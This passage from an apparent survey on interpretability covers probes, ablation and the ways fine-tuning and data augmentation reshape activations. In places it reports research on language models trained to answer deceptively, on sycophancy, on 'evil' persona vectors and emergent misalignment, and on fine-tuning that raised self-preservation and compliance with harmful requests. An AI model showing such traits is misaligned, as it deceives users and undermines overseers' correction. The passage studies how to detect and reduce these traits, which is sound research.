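The contrast with perfect clustering is less striking than it looks, because the activations came from runs with the character description in the prompt, while GPT-4o-mini was given only the answers. In a version without the descriptions, where the situation alone was meant to bring out one kind of sycophancy, probes at layer 18 still reached 96.7%. But Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be picking up patterns in the situations' wording.

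### A probe for truth

Ablating a whole set of directions can't show which parts of it matter. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

The directions *d* and the constant *b* are the same for every input, while the strengths *f* vary, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input. Ideally each direction, or feature, stands for something recognisable, though training doesn't guarantee this.

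In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder with 16,384 features to decompose a truth probe. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. At layer 20, the probe's direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

The features were ranked in two ways. The probe ranking used |*w* · *d*|, which is large when a feature's direction *d* lies close to the probe's direction *w*. The output ranking used the gradient of the model's score difference ("True" minus "False") with respect to each feature's strength. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

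Next they removed groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped between "True" and "False". Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

The gap shrank when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. A high gradient alone was not enough to flip many answers either, since the top 16 features in the output ranking flipped only 5.4%.

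The formula from the start of this section explains why either ranking can fail. Removing a feature displaces the activation by −*f* × *d*, so the output changes by about

−*f* × (gradient with respect to *f*)

A feature with a high gradient has no effect on inputs where its strength is zero. The probe ranking leaves out both the strength and the gradient. Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their actual contribution to the probe's reading, which includes their strength. Removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, while removing 16 shared features in the same comparison flipped 12.1%.

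Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The model therefore uses the direction to some extent, although an AUROC of 0.98 might suggest a much larger effect. The flip rate doesn't count changes too small to switch an answer between "True" and "False".

Even the question of which features a probe relies on may have no definite answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions. Tiwari and colleagues found this with a more common kind of probe, logistic regression. Its training accuracy was at least 98% whatever penalty they put on large weights. But when they listed the top 30 features for the least and most heavily penalised versions, only 7% of the distinct features across the two lists appeared in both.

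### Tokens in a counting network

Activations can also affect the output even when a probe can recover little information from them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid. This type of image classifier cuts the image into patches and processes them as tokens, much as a language model processes words. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches and is used to produce the final answer.

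Their test was activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose one image contains a square and a rectangle, and a second contains only the square. If copying the square's activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from 1 to 2, that activation carried something that affects the count.

In the middle layers, copying the square's tokens from one image to the other changed the answer, even though the square looks the same in both images. Yet linear probes could not reliably decode the total count from the shapes' tokens at those layers. In the last layers, probes on the same tokens were over 90% accurate, but copying them no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token were about 90% accurate in the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the last layers.

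The last-layer result follows from the network's structure. Once attention stops moving information from the patches to CLS, the gradient of the answer with respect to the patch tokens is zero, however well separated those tokens are.

The poor decodability in the middle layers is less certain, because each probe had about 750 training examples with 768 numbers each, which may be too few to find a weak signal. Patching also copies the whole activation, so the part that changed the answer may not have been a count. In a test with three shapes, copying the rectangle's token into an image that contained only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. Huang and Chang studied one network and 20 pairs of images, so the pattern may not be general. Even so, their result means that a low separation score is not good evidence that the network ignores an activation.

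### Reading a hierarchy and controlling it

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) compared decoding and control across four language models and five subject areas, using facts such as "Tokyo is part of Japan". For each parent concept, such as Japan, they estimated a direction in the activations of the things that belong to it.

Accuracy in the table below is how often these directions identified the right parent of a new item. Control is how often subtracting the right parent's direction and adding another parent's, such as France's, made the model favour that other parent.

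| Accuracy / control | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

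In the Llama models, concepts that were easy to decode were usually fairly easy to control, except for research topics. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the parents of organisms 80% of the time but controlled the answer only 12% of the time.

Over all 20 combinations, accuracy and control have a correlation of about 0.62, but most of it comes from research topics, which score low on both. Without them, the correlation is about 0.14, which is little support for using one to predict the other.

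The directions matter in at least some of the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, displacements along the estimated directions succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random displacements of the same length. Averaging the activations of the items under each parent gave much worse directions, with an accuracy of 0.40 and control of 0.16. This is a reason for caution about relying on centroids, since swapping one average for another is a displacement between two centroids.

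Directions estimated from one subject area often identified parents in another, but rarely controlled the answers there. A model with a low control score may still use the concept, because the researchers may have found the wrong direction or applied it at the wrong strength.

### When ablation gives the wrong answer

Many of the negative results above rely on ablation, which can miss a concept that the network uses. The simplest reason is that ablation may fail to remove the concept. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), removing the direction for a truth-related signal left the signal fully decodable from the rest of the activation. Removing more directions at layer 24 left probe scores of 0.91 to 1.00. The study rightly treats the lack of effect on behaviour as uninterpretable, not as evidence that the network doesn't use the signal. Elazar and colleagues avoided this problem within a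 layer by repeating the removal until linear probes could no longer detect the concept. But a later layer could still use non-linear traces of it or recover the information from other tokens.

Ablation can also target the wrong stage of a computation. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer networks on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To choose the next closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could estimate how deeply nested each position was, but in the harder versions of the task, removing the directions that encoded this depth did not lower accuracy. Blocking the single attention link to the correct opening bracket lowered accuracy on pairs of brackets that were far apart by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 for a random link.

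The network may have used depth as well as the link. Changes to the vectors that determine where attention goes suggested that the depth directions helped to set up the link, so Sharma and colleagues think the attention mechanism probably uses them.

Ablation can also cause the opposite error, because it can produce an activation that would never occur naturally. In the example at the start of this report, ablation moved the polite centroid (5, 2) and the neutral centroid (2, 2) to (0, 2). If requests scatter around their centroids with a standard deviation of about 0.5, (0, 2) is about four standard deviations from the nearest centroid. A later unit that switches on only when the first number falls below 0.5 would then change the output, although it plays no part in how the network normally handles polite or neutral requests.

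Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention, including shifting activations along a difference of means, produce such unnatural activations. They consider these activations harmless if the unnatural part lies in the behavioural null-space, but misleading if it activates a normally dormant pathway. It is unclear how often that happens. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of an activation can work through a dormant pathway, but Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice.

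One partial remedy is to set the component along the direction to its baseline average instead of zero. In the example, this moves the average polite request to (2, 2), where neutral requests normally lie. It also shows what the network would have done if the request had been neutral, which is more useful to know than the effect of setting the component to zero.

### Separated directions that do control the output

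Some difference-of-means directions pass a demanding ablation test. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both images and text. For Chameleon-7B, they took the direction between the average text-token and image-token vectors and removed it from the activations at layer 5 while the model answered text-only questions.

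Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on following navigation instructions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had a comparably selective effect. The 27.6-point drop may be slightly high because the effect was strongest at layer 5, but removing the direction from the first eight layers together lowered navigation accuracy by a similar 27.2 points. The same removal lowered accuracy by only 2 points in LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained without images.

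The direction separates text from images, but the model evidently uses it for spatial reasoning. So the concept a direction separates may not be what the model uses that direction for.

In another model, BAGEL, the result depended on which of two image pathways the direction came from. The direction from the pathway that generates images selectively affected spatial tasks. In the pathway that interprets images, a probe along the text–image direction was 73% accurate, but removing that direction did not selectively impair spatial reasoning.

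The amount of variation along a direction was a poor guide to its importance. In Chameleon-7B, the direction that mattered for navigation accounted for only 0.14% of the activations' squared length at layer 5 after the mean was subtracted. In BAGEL's interpreting pathway, the direction without a selective effect lay close to the main axis of variation in the differences between text and image activations.

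## How does fine-tuning change separation, and does behaviour change with it?

Researchers can record a network's activations on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning, and check whether behaviour changes when the activations do. This is a fairer test than comparing different concepts in a finished network, because the inputs and starting weights are the same. But there are two distances to measure, and they can change independently.

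### The gap and the shift

One distance is the gap between the concept and baseline centroids inside each model. The other is the shift of an input's activation between the original model and the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning moves the average concept activation by *s*₁ and the average baseline activation by *s*₀, then

new gap vector = old gap vector + *s*₁ − *s*₀

The round clouds in the earlier example have centroids (0, 10) and (3, 10). If fine-tuning moves every activation by (0, 4), the average shift is 4 units, but the gap between the centroids stays at 3. If it moves the baseline points by (−2, 0) and the concept points by (2, 0), the average shift is zero, but the gap grows from 3 to 7. A model that has learned to answer everyone politely might resemble the first case, with changed behaviour but the same gap between polite and neutral requests.

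The shift is meaningful only if the coordinates mean roughly the same thing in both models. This assumption is more reasonable for a fine-tuned model, which starts from the original's weights, than for two networks trained from different random weights, where it would be a poor one.

### Clusters without a classifier

In *DIRECTPROBE*, an early study of separation, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) wanted a measure that didn't depend on the choice of probe, because the same classifier's accuracy could vary by about 8% between training runs. Their method starts by treating every activation as its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters that share a label, unless the merged cluster would overlap with one that has a different label. It stops when no more merges are possible.

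Two clusters overlap if their convex hulls do. A convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. The hulls are separate if some *w* and *b* satisfy

*w* · *h* + *b* ≥ 1 for every point in one cluster, and ≤ −1 for every point in the other

The shortest such *w* also gives the width of the gap between the hulls, 2/‖*w*‖. For the round clouds, the gap is 1, the distance from (1, 10) to (2, 10). Stretching the second coordinate changes the spread-normalised distance *S* but not the gap, although a single stray point can change the gap.

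If the method ends with one cluster per label, a straight boundary can separate any two labels. If it ends with more clusters than labels, at least one label is split into clusters that cannot be merged without overlapping another label.

Zhou and Srikumar measured the gaps between labels in the last layer of BERT before and after fine-tuning on five language tasks. The smallest gap between any two labels grew 2.6 to 11 times larger, and the best classifier's accuracy on new data rose by 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points. But a larger increase in the gap didn't always come with a larger increase in accuracy. The gap grew elevenfold for semantic relations between nouns and only tripled for grammatical dependencies, yet accuracy rose by nearly the same amount, 3.2 and 3.3 points respectively.

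Within a single model, the distances between labels better predicted which ones a classifier would confuse. In one task, the classifier had to name the function of a preposition, such as marking a place or a time. Zhou and Srikumar divided the range of distances into three bands of equal width. The band with the shortest distances contained 324 of the 780 pairs of labels but 97% of the errors.

### Where accuracy did not follow

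*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, also by Zhou and Srikumar (2021), covered five sizes of BERT and five tasks. In the smallest model, words from 17 parts of speech formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards, and accuracy rose from 90.8% to 91.7%. When the same model was fine-tuned to sort questions into 50 types, the number of clusters fell from 399 to 51 and accuracy rose from 68% to 84%.

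For preposition function, fine-tuning reduced the smallest model's clusters from 402 to one per label. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.4%, well within the variation between probe runs. So fine-tuning can make training activations perfectly separable without any real gain on new examples.

Accuracy fell in one of the 25 combinations of model and task, from 86.3% to 85.1%, again for preposition function. Zhou and Srikumar noticed that the training and test sets also diverged most in this combination. They correlated the gaps between pairs of labels in the training set with those in the test set, and the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.44. This case is weak evidence, because the drop in accuracy amounts to about five of the 457 test examples.

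Their best experiment fine-tuned BERT-base on one task and measured the gaps between labels for another. They predicted that training on parts of speech would make preposition functions harder to distinguish, because this training rewards grouping all prepositions together. The table shows the results for the 40 preposition functions, with distances measured from each label to its nearest neighbour.

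| Fine-tuned on | Labels further away | Labels closer | Average change | Accuracy on preposition function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.8% |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.6% |
| Preposition role (a related task) | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.5% |
| Part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.2% |

Accuracy changes in the same direction as the gaps in every row. The two gains are about eight and four test examples, but the loss after part-of-speech training is about 21, which is harder to attribute to chance. The labels in the training data stayed linearly separable even after that training, so a yes-or-no test of separability would not have detected the change.

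These results have two weaknesses as evidence about behaviour. Zhou and Srikumar measured the accuracy of new classifiers they trained on the activations, not the accuracy of the fine-tuned network's own answers. The gaps are also raw distances, so they would widen if the activations grew larger overall. The labels moved in different directions and by different amounts, which rules out pure rescaling, but Zhou and Srikumar didn't divide the gaps by the spread.

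### The same accuracy from different geometry

Few-shot prompting also prepares a model for a task, by placing a few solved examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared it with fine-tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. They looked for dense groups of activations at the last token, without using labels, and then compared the groups with the questions' subjects and answer letters. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance.

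With five examples in the prompt, the early layers of Llama 3 8B grouped the questions by subject, with an index of up to 0.82. Without examples, the index stayed below 0.27. Fine-tuning mainly changed the later layers, which grouped the questions by answer letter. The index for that grouping reached about 0.25 after fine-tuning but stayed below 0.05 with five examples in the prompt. Yet accuracy was nearly the same, at 64.8% with fine-tuning and 65.1% with the examples.

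The early layers may form subject clusters simply because prompts on the same subject share most of their text. MMLU supplies only five example questions per subject, so if the examples match the subject of the question, as is usual, every five-shot prompt about chemistry contains the same five examples.

The results for answer letters show more clearly why performance shouldn't be inferred from clusters. When the prompt contained no examples, the index fell to about 0.05 in the last layers of Llama 3 70B, but the model still answered 75% of the questions correctly. This was ten percentage points more than the fine-tuned 8B model, whose clusters matched the answers more closely. Doimo and colleagues explain that an activation only has to be on the correct side of a boundary for the answer to be right. Dense groups form when activations move away from the boundaries, which reflects the model's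 confidence. In the 70B model, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning produced more similar clusters, with indices of 0.35–0.40 and about 0.45 respectively.

### Repeating the measurements in newer models

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) reports the same merging of clusters in more recent language models. Many small clusters became a few larger ones, while the points within each cluster spread out in more directions. But the adjusted Rand index was generally lower after fine-tuning, and the paper concludes that the index doesn't directly predict how well a model generates text.

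Separation between activations on training and held-out data has been a more reliable warning sign. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) followed 90 fine-tuning runs with RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B on six language tasks. The average gap between training and validation accuracy grew from 12.4 to 16.7 percentage points between about the second and the tenth pass through the data. In every run, two measures of the separation between training and validation activations were positively correlated with this gap.

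Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if they are unrelated. With a fitted time trend removed, the correlation for one of the measures was still positive in 79 to 89 of the 90 runs, depending on the shape of the trend. The two quantities also tended to change together from one pass to the next in at least 85 runs. These results are good evidence of a link, and the distance between class centroids can't explain it, because one of the measures compares only examples with the same label. But the separation here is between seen and unseen examples and grows as the model overfits, so a larger separation score can accompany worse generalisation.

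Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and used a linear probe to distinguish the "honest" activations from the "dishonest" ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.73 to 0.84 before fine-tuning, when only the texts differed, and nearly 1 afterwards.

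Zolfaghari also fine-tuned two control copies on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. Probes also distinguished these two models almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. Any two fine-tuned copies seem to differ in ways a probe can detect, so a perfect score doesn't show that the models represent honesty.

The study argues that honesty is largely separate from the fingerprint because the two directions are nearly at right angles, with average cosines below 0.05. This argument is weak because, if each pair of fine-tuned models has its own fingerprint, two unrelated fingerprints would also be nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. A better test would be to train the probe on one honest–dishonest pair and apply it to another pair that was trained separately.

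The probes also transferred to MMLU questions with AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00, but that test used the same pairs of models, with the same fingerprints. On paraphrases of the original questions, the AUROC fell to 0.52–0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the wording, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the MMLU questions differ even more from the originals in wording.

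### Shifts along a trait direction

A direction defined before fine-tuning avoids part of this problem, because it can't reflect characteristics specific to the fine-tuned model. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Persona Vectors* for three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts.

A language model uses a description of the trait to write questions and pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers discard those that don't follow the instruction. They average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, then subtract the mean for answers that lack the trait from the mean for answers that show it. This difference of means is the persona vector *v*.

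Next, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on a range of datasets. Some showed a trait openly, while others contained errors in subjects such as medicine or mathematics. For each fine-tuned model, they measured

shift = (average fine-tuned activation − average original activation) · *v*/‖*v*‖

at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. The correlation between this shift and how strongly the answers showed the trait was 0.76 to 0.97, depending on the trait and the model. In a straight-line fit, the shift would account for 58% to 94% of the variation between fine-tuned models.

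These correlations between activations and behaviour are among the highest in this literature, but two features of the experiment make them less surprising. The datasets were designed to range from harmless to severely flawed, and a wide range of severity raises any correlation with severity. The traits also tended to change together. The shift along one trait's vector had correlations of 0.34 to 0.86 with the expression of a different trait, so in some cases it predicted that trait nearly as well as the trait's own vector did.

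A partial correlation would show how much of the result is specific to the trait. With *a* the shift along the right vector, *b* the shift along the wrong one, and *e* the trait expressed, it is

(*r*(*a*, *e*) − *r*(*b*, *e*) *r*(*a*, *b*)) / √((1 − *r*(*b*, *e*)²)(1 − *r*(*a*, *b*)²))

Suppose the shift along the right vector correlates at 0.9 with the trait, the shift along the wrong one correlates at 0.8 with it, and the two shifts correlate at 0.85 with each other. The partial correlation with the trait is then about 0.70 for the right vector, holding the wrong one fixed, and about 0.15 for the wrong vector, holding the right one fixed. The trait can therefore be linked specifically to the right vector even when the wrong one also correlates highly with it, but the range of 0.76 to 0.97 doesn't establish such a link by itself.

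There is independent evidence that many traits change together whatever the training data. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models on 24 traits, one at a time, using 50 examples of each, and scored the answers for all the other traits. To predict how a trait would change, they averaged its changes after training on the other traits. This average, which they call drift, had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the actual changes. For Qwen3.5-9B, drift pointed back towards the model before its assistant training, with a correlation of 0.88 across traits.

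A large part of any shift may therefore be a general loss of the assistant's trained character. Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned on data designed to show no particular trait. This would be a useful control for persona vectors. If neutral data moved the activations almost as far along the "evil" vector as harmful data did, we could learn little about the harmful content from the shift.

*The Geometry of Learning* reaches a similar conclusion about weights. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found that changes to the matrices that control attention favoured the directions in which activations already varied most. This held for continued pretraining and two kinds of assistant training, so they attribute it to the stage of training rather than the objective.

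### Forecasting from the training data

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict the change before training. For each prompt in the dataset, they took the response in the data and the response the original model would have given, and averaged the activations over each. They then computed

projection difference = average of (data activation − own activation) · *v*/‖*v*‖

Subtracting the projection of the model's own response matters because some prompts lead to high projections whatever the answer. A crime story might score highly on "evil" even if the model would have written much the same story itself, in which case training on it would change the model little. The projection difference predicted which datasets would strengthen a trait and helped flag individual training examples.

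Projections onto trait vectors can only detect traits that someone has thought to check. Hunter and colleagues found that training on cooperation made all three of their models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that training models to claim sentience raised self-preservation. People checking a dataset of cooperative answers may not think to measure either one. It is not known whether projections onto the right vectors would have revealed these side effects.

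Hunter and colleagues' other forecasts are useful baselines for an activation-based method to beat. Training a different model on the same data predicted the side effects with a rank correlation of 0.71. Instructing the same model to show the trait gave 0.58, no better than drift. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions from descriptions of the traits and tests reached about 0.35 at best. These figures cover only traits that the training didn't target, so they can't be compared directly with those for persona vectors.

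### Traces on unrelated text

A persona vector requires a guess about what the training changed, but Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They fed 10,000 ordinary web texts, unrelated to the training topic, to a model before and after fine-tuning. They then took the difference between the two versions' middle-layer activations and averaged it across texts, separately for each of the first five tokens.

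The researchers translated each average difference into words by inserting it into a simple prompt and recording the tokens the model was then most likely to produce. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these included "culinary". At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model. Adding the difference to the activations while the model generated text also made its output resemble the training data, even when the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

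To avoid relying on their own interpretation, Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the training had been about. They used 33 models with four kinds of hidden training, including false facts and bad medical advice. With the activation results and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 questions but no activation results identified it for 39%.

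The average difference is almost entirely a shift, with little change in the gap between concept and baseline. Subtracting a baseline centroid from a concept centroid in the same model cancels any shift common to all texts, so a separation score could miss it completely. Such a shift may also explain some of Zolfaghari's fingerprints, since it would let a probe recognise the model from any text.

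Minder and colleagues then tested whether the displacement had any effect. With *d* the average difference, they ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along *d* with the original model's:

*h*′ = *h*(fine-tuned) + [(*h*(original) − *h*(fine-tuned)) · *d*/‖*d*‖²] *d*

Removing the displacement caused by fine-tuning made all three models tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. In the third, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than for comparison directions, so that result is inconclusive. The displacement looks like overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a constant push towards cake lowers the loss, and nothing in the training penalises that push on text about other subjects.

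If so, adding unrelated text should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents reduced it substantially. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average score was no longer above the level for identifying the broad topic.

The effect on behaviour was smaller. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, belief in the false facts declined much less than in Llama 3.2 1B, where the trace disappeared fastest. A model can therefore acquire most of the intended behaviour with little average displacement. Ordinary assistant training is a clearer example because it changes a model's behaviour a great deal but left almost no readable trace. A small displacement is therefore poor evidence that training changed little, though a large one is good evidence of training on a narrow topic.

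### Removing a concept during training

These comparisons leave open whether the directions help determine what a model learns. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* by removing directions during training. Their main case was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

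They first fine-tuned a model in the usual way and found the main directions in which its activations differed from the original's. They read the texts that scored highest or lowest along each direction and picked the directions associated with concepts such as crime or violence. In a second method, they took directions from a sparse autoencoder. Then they fine-tuned the original model again, ablating the chosen directions at every step. Because the ablation also blocks gradients along these directions, the model has to learn a solution that doesn't use them. After training, the model runs without ablation.

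The new models still wrote insecure code, but gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers. When the directions came from the activation differences, misaligned answers fell 18-fold for a Qwen model and sixfold for a Mistral model. Less learning overall doesn't explain the drop, because models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned at the same level of insecure code.

Removing the directions that the researchers picked by reading examples reduced misalignment more than removing random directions, and also more than removing the top-ranked ones, along which fine-tuning had moved the activations most. This is a reason not to rank concepts by the size of their shift.

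The method also worked on some multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue accompanied the right answer throughout the training data. On test questions where the cue accompanied a wrong answer, the method raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. It failed on a task that required telling two grammatical concepts apart, because the researchers couldn't isolate the right features. kh4dien and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to compensate for the removal, or learn a different, unanticipated mistake.

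Minder and colleagues tried to reduce their traces with concept ablation, with limited success. The two results come from different models and kinds of training, but they fit the evidence from mixing in unrelated data that the readable trace and the learned behaviour can respond differently to the same remedy.

### Adding a concept, or training on it directly

Chen and colleagues added the unwanted persona vector during training, which seems like the opposite of ablating it but also limited the change in the trait. A reader of kh4dien and colleagues' post pointed out this contrast. Ablation makes the direction useless for the training task, whereas adding the vector means the model doesn't need to learn the shift itself. Suppose the training answers are easier to predict if the model's activations move by 3 along the "evil" vector. If the researchers supply the 3, changing the weights to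 produce it would do little to improve the predictions. When they stop adding the vector after training, the model is close to where it started on that trait.

One can also put the activations into the training objective itself. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the right tokens and lets the activations go wherever they need to. A loss such as

1 − cos(*h*, *v*)

instead rewards activations that point along *v*, whatever the model then writes. In an experiment with this kind of loss on Llama-2-13b-chat, *v* was an honesty direction taken from true and false statements. Training could push the loss as low as desired while the text stayed coherent, although going too far produced nonsense.

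The effect on behaviour depended on the test. On 14 everyday moral questions, such as whether to keep a lost wallet, models whose activations were trained towards honesty gave the most honest answers and those trained away from it gave the fewest, with models fine-tuned on honest or dishonest answers in between. On factual statements, the models trained away from honesty mostly called everything false or answered almost at random. Ordinary fine-tuning on wrong answers was much better at making the model call true statements false and false ones true.

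Another version of the training removed the honesty direction at layer 14. The similarity to that direction fell to zero there, but at the other layers it followed the same pattern as in the original model.

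## What does data augmentation do to separation?

A network trained with data augmentation has to give the same answer to every altered copy of a photograph. This plausibly moves its activations for those copies closer together, which is why people usually expect augmentation to reduce the spread within each class and raise separation scores. However, researchers usually compute these scores on unaltered inputs, where the spread may not shrink.

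### Less spread around the same centroids

In the earlier example, stretching the second coordinate lowered the spread-normalised distance *S* but left *d*′ unchanged. Augmentation can undo that stretch. Suppose that coordinate reflects how a photograph was cropped, and training on random crops shrinks its standard deviation tenfold. *S* then rises from 0.42 back to 3, although the centroids haven't moved and the concept is no easier to read.

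*d*′ rises only if the spread shrinks along the line between the centroids. In the round clouds, halving the standard deviation of the first coordinate raises *d*′ from 4.24 to 8.49 and *S* from 3 to 3.79. Halving the standard deviation of the second coordinate instead raises *S* by the same amount but doesn't change *d*′. A higher *S* after training with augmentation could therefore mean that the concept has become easier to read, or only that the network ignores something unrelated to the concept.

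Augmentation can also reduce separation. Training on greyscale copies may make a network less sensitive to colour, so its activations for red and green apples may move closer together. That would make the concept "apple" easier to separate from other concepts, but "red" harder.

### Copies and clean images

Pulling augmented copies of a photograph together doesn't necessarily reduce the spread of ordinary test images, because a set of those doesn't contain several copies of the same photograph. It reduces the spread if the test images differ in the same ways as the copies, for instance in framing. But developers also train on images with heavy random noise, which ordinary photographs lack. A network could learn to ignore this noise without moving any two clean photographs closer together. He, Williams and Harvey (2026) make this objection to the usual account in *How Data Augmentation Shapes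 Neural Representations*.

Augmentation can keep classes from forming tight clusters. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that Papyan and colleagues did not use it when they trained the classifiers whose activations moved towards one point per class. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) compares the image classifier ResNet-152 trained with and without random mirror images. The version with mirror images never reached 100% accuracy, and its activations did not collapse to their class centroids. The evidence is a two-dimensional map of the activations, which can distort distances, but it fits Papyan and colleagues' finding that collapse begins only after a network has stopped making training errors.

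### Smooth paths through a space of shapes

He and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different kinds and amounts of augmentation, then recorded each network's activations for the same 10,000 clean test images. They compared whole clouds of activations. For each network, they subtracted the mean activation and rescaled the cloud to a standard size, which gives a matrix *Z* with one row per image. They then rotated or reflected one cloud to match the other as closely as possible, and computed

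distance = arccos(max over *O* of trace(*Z*₂ᵀ *Z*₁ *O*))

where *O* ranges over all rotations and reflections. The result is an angle, and it is zero when the two clouds have exactly the same shape.

As the researchers added more noise to the training images, the shape of a ResNet-18's activations changed along a smooth path. A linear regression on the aligned activations could predict fairly well how much noise had been used to train a network left out of the fit. The order disappeared when the researchers skipped the rotation step of the alignment, although all the networks had the same random seed and so started from the same weights. It is therefore unsafe to compare raw coordinates between networks trained with different augmentation, even if they share a seed.

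He and colleagues compared the size of these changes with the effect of changing the seed. They added noise to a square patch of each training image, then measured the distance between networks trained with and without the noise from the same seed, and the distance between networks trained with the same noise from different seeds. With weak noise, the two distances were similar. The effect of the noise became clearly larger than that of the seed only at a noise level of about 0.2, in both ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. So if a separation score changes after mild augmentation, the researcher should check whether a new seed changes it just as much.

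Different kinds of augmentation changed the shape in different directions. He et al. compared eight kinds, including rotation, cropping and greyscale, and measured the angle between each pair of paths where they leave the unaugmented network. The angles ranged from about 60 to 81 degrees. Random directions in a space this large would be almost exactly at right angles to each other, so the paths probably have something in common.

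The researchers also averaged the predicted probabilities of pairs of networks trained with different kinds of augmentation. The larger the angle between the two networks' paths, the more the combination's accuracy exceeded the average accuracy of its members. This connects geometry with accuracy on new images, but eight methods give only 28 pairs, and each method appears in seven of them, so the pairs aren't independent.

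He and colleagues measured the whole representation, not one concept against a baseline. If the shape distance between two networks is zero, *S* and *d*′ must be the same in both, because neither changes when a cloud is moved, rotated or uniformly rescaled. But a distance above zero doesn't show whether a concept became more or less separated. In the round clouds, widening the gap between the centroids from 3 to 6 doubles *d*′ to 8.49, and narrowing it from 3 to 1.74 lowers *d*′ to 2.46, but both changes give a shape distance of 0.27 radians.

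Their results for individual images suggest that the effect would depend on the concept. After training with a 3% chance of greyscale, a few images moved much more than average. In an early layer of ResNet-18, the images that moved most tended to share simple visual features, such as bright backgrounds or diagonal edges. A direct test would compute *d*′ for several concepts on the same clean, held-out images, in networks trained with and without augmentation from several seeds. He and colleagues did not run this test, but their networks would suit it.

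### Learning from copies without labels

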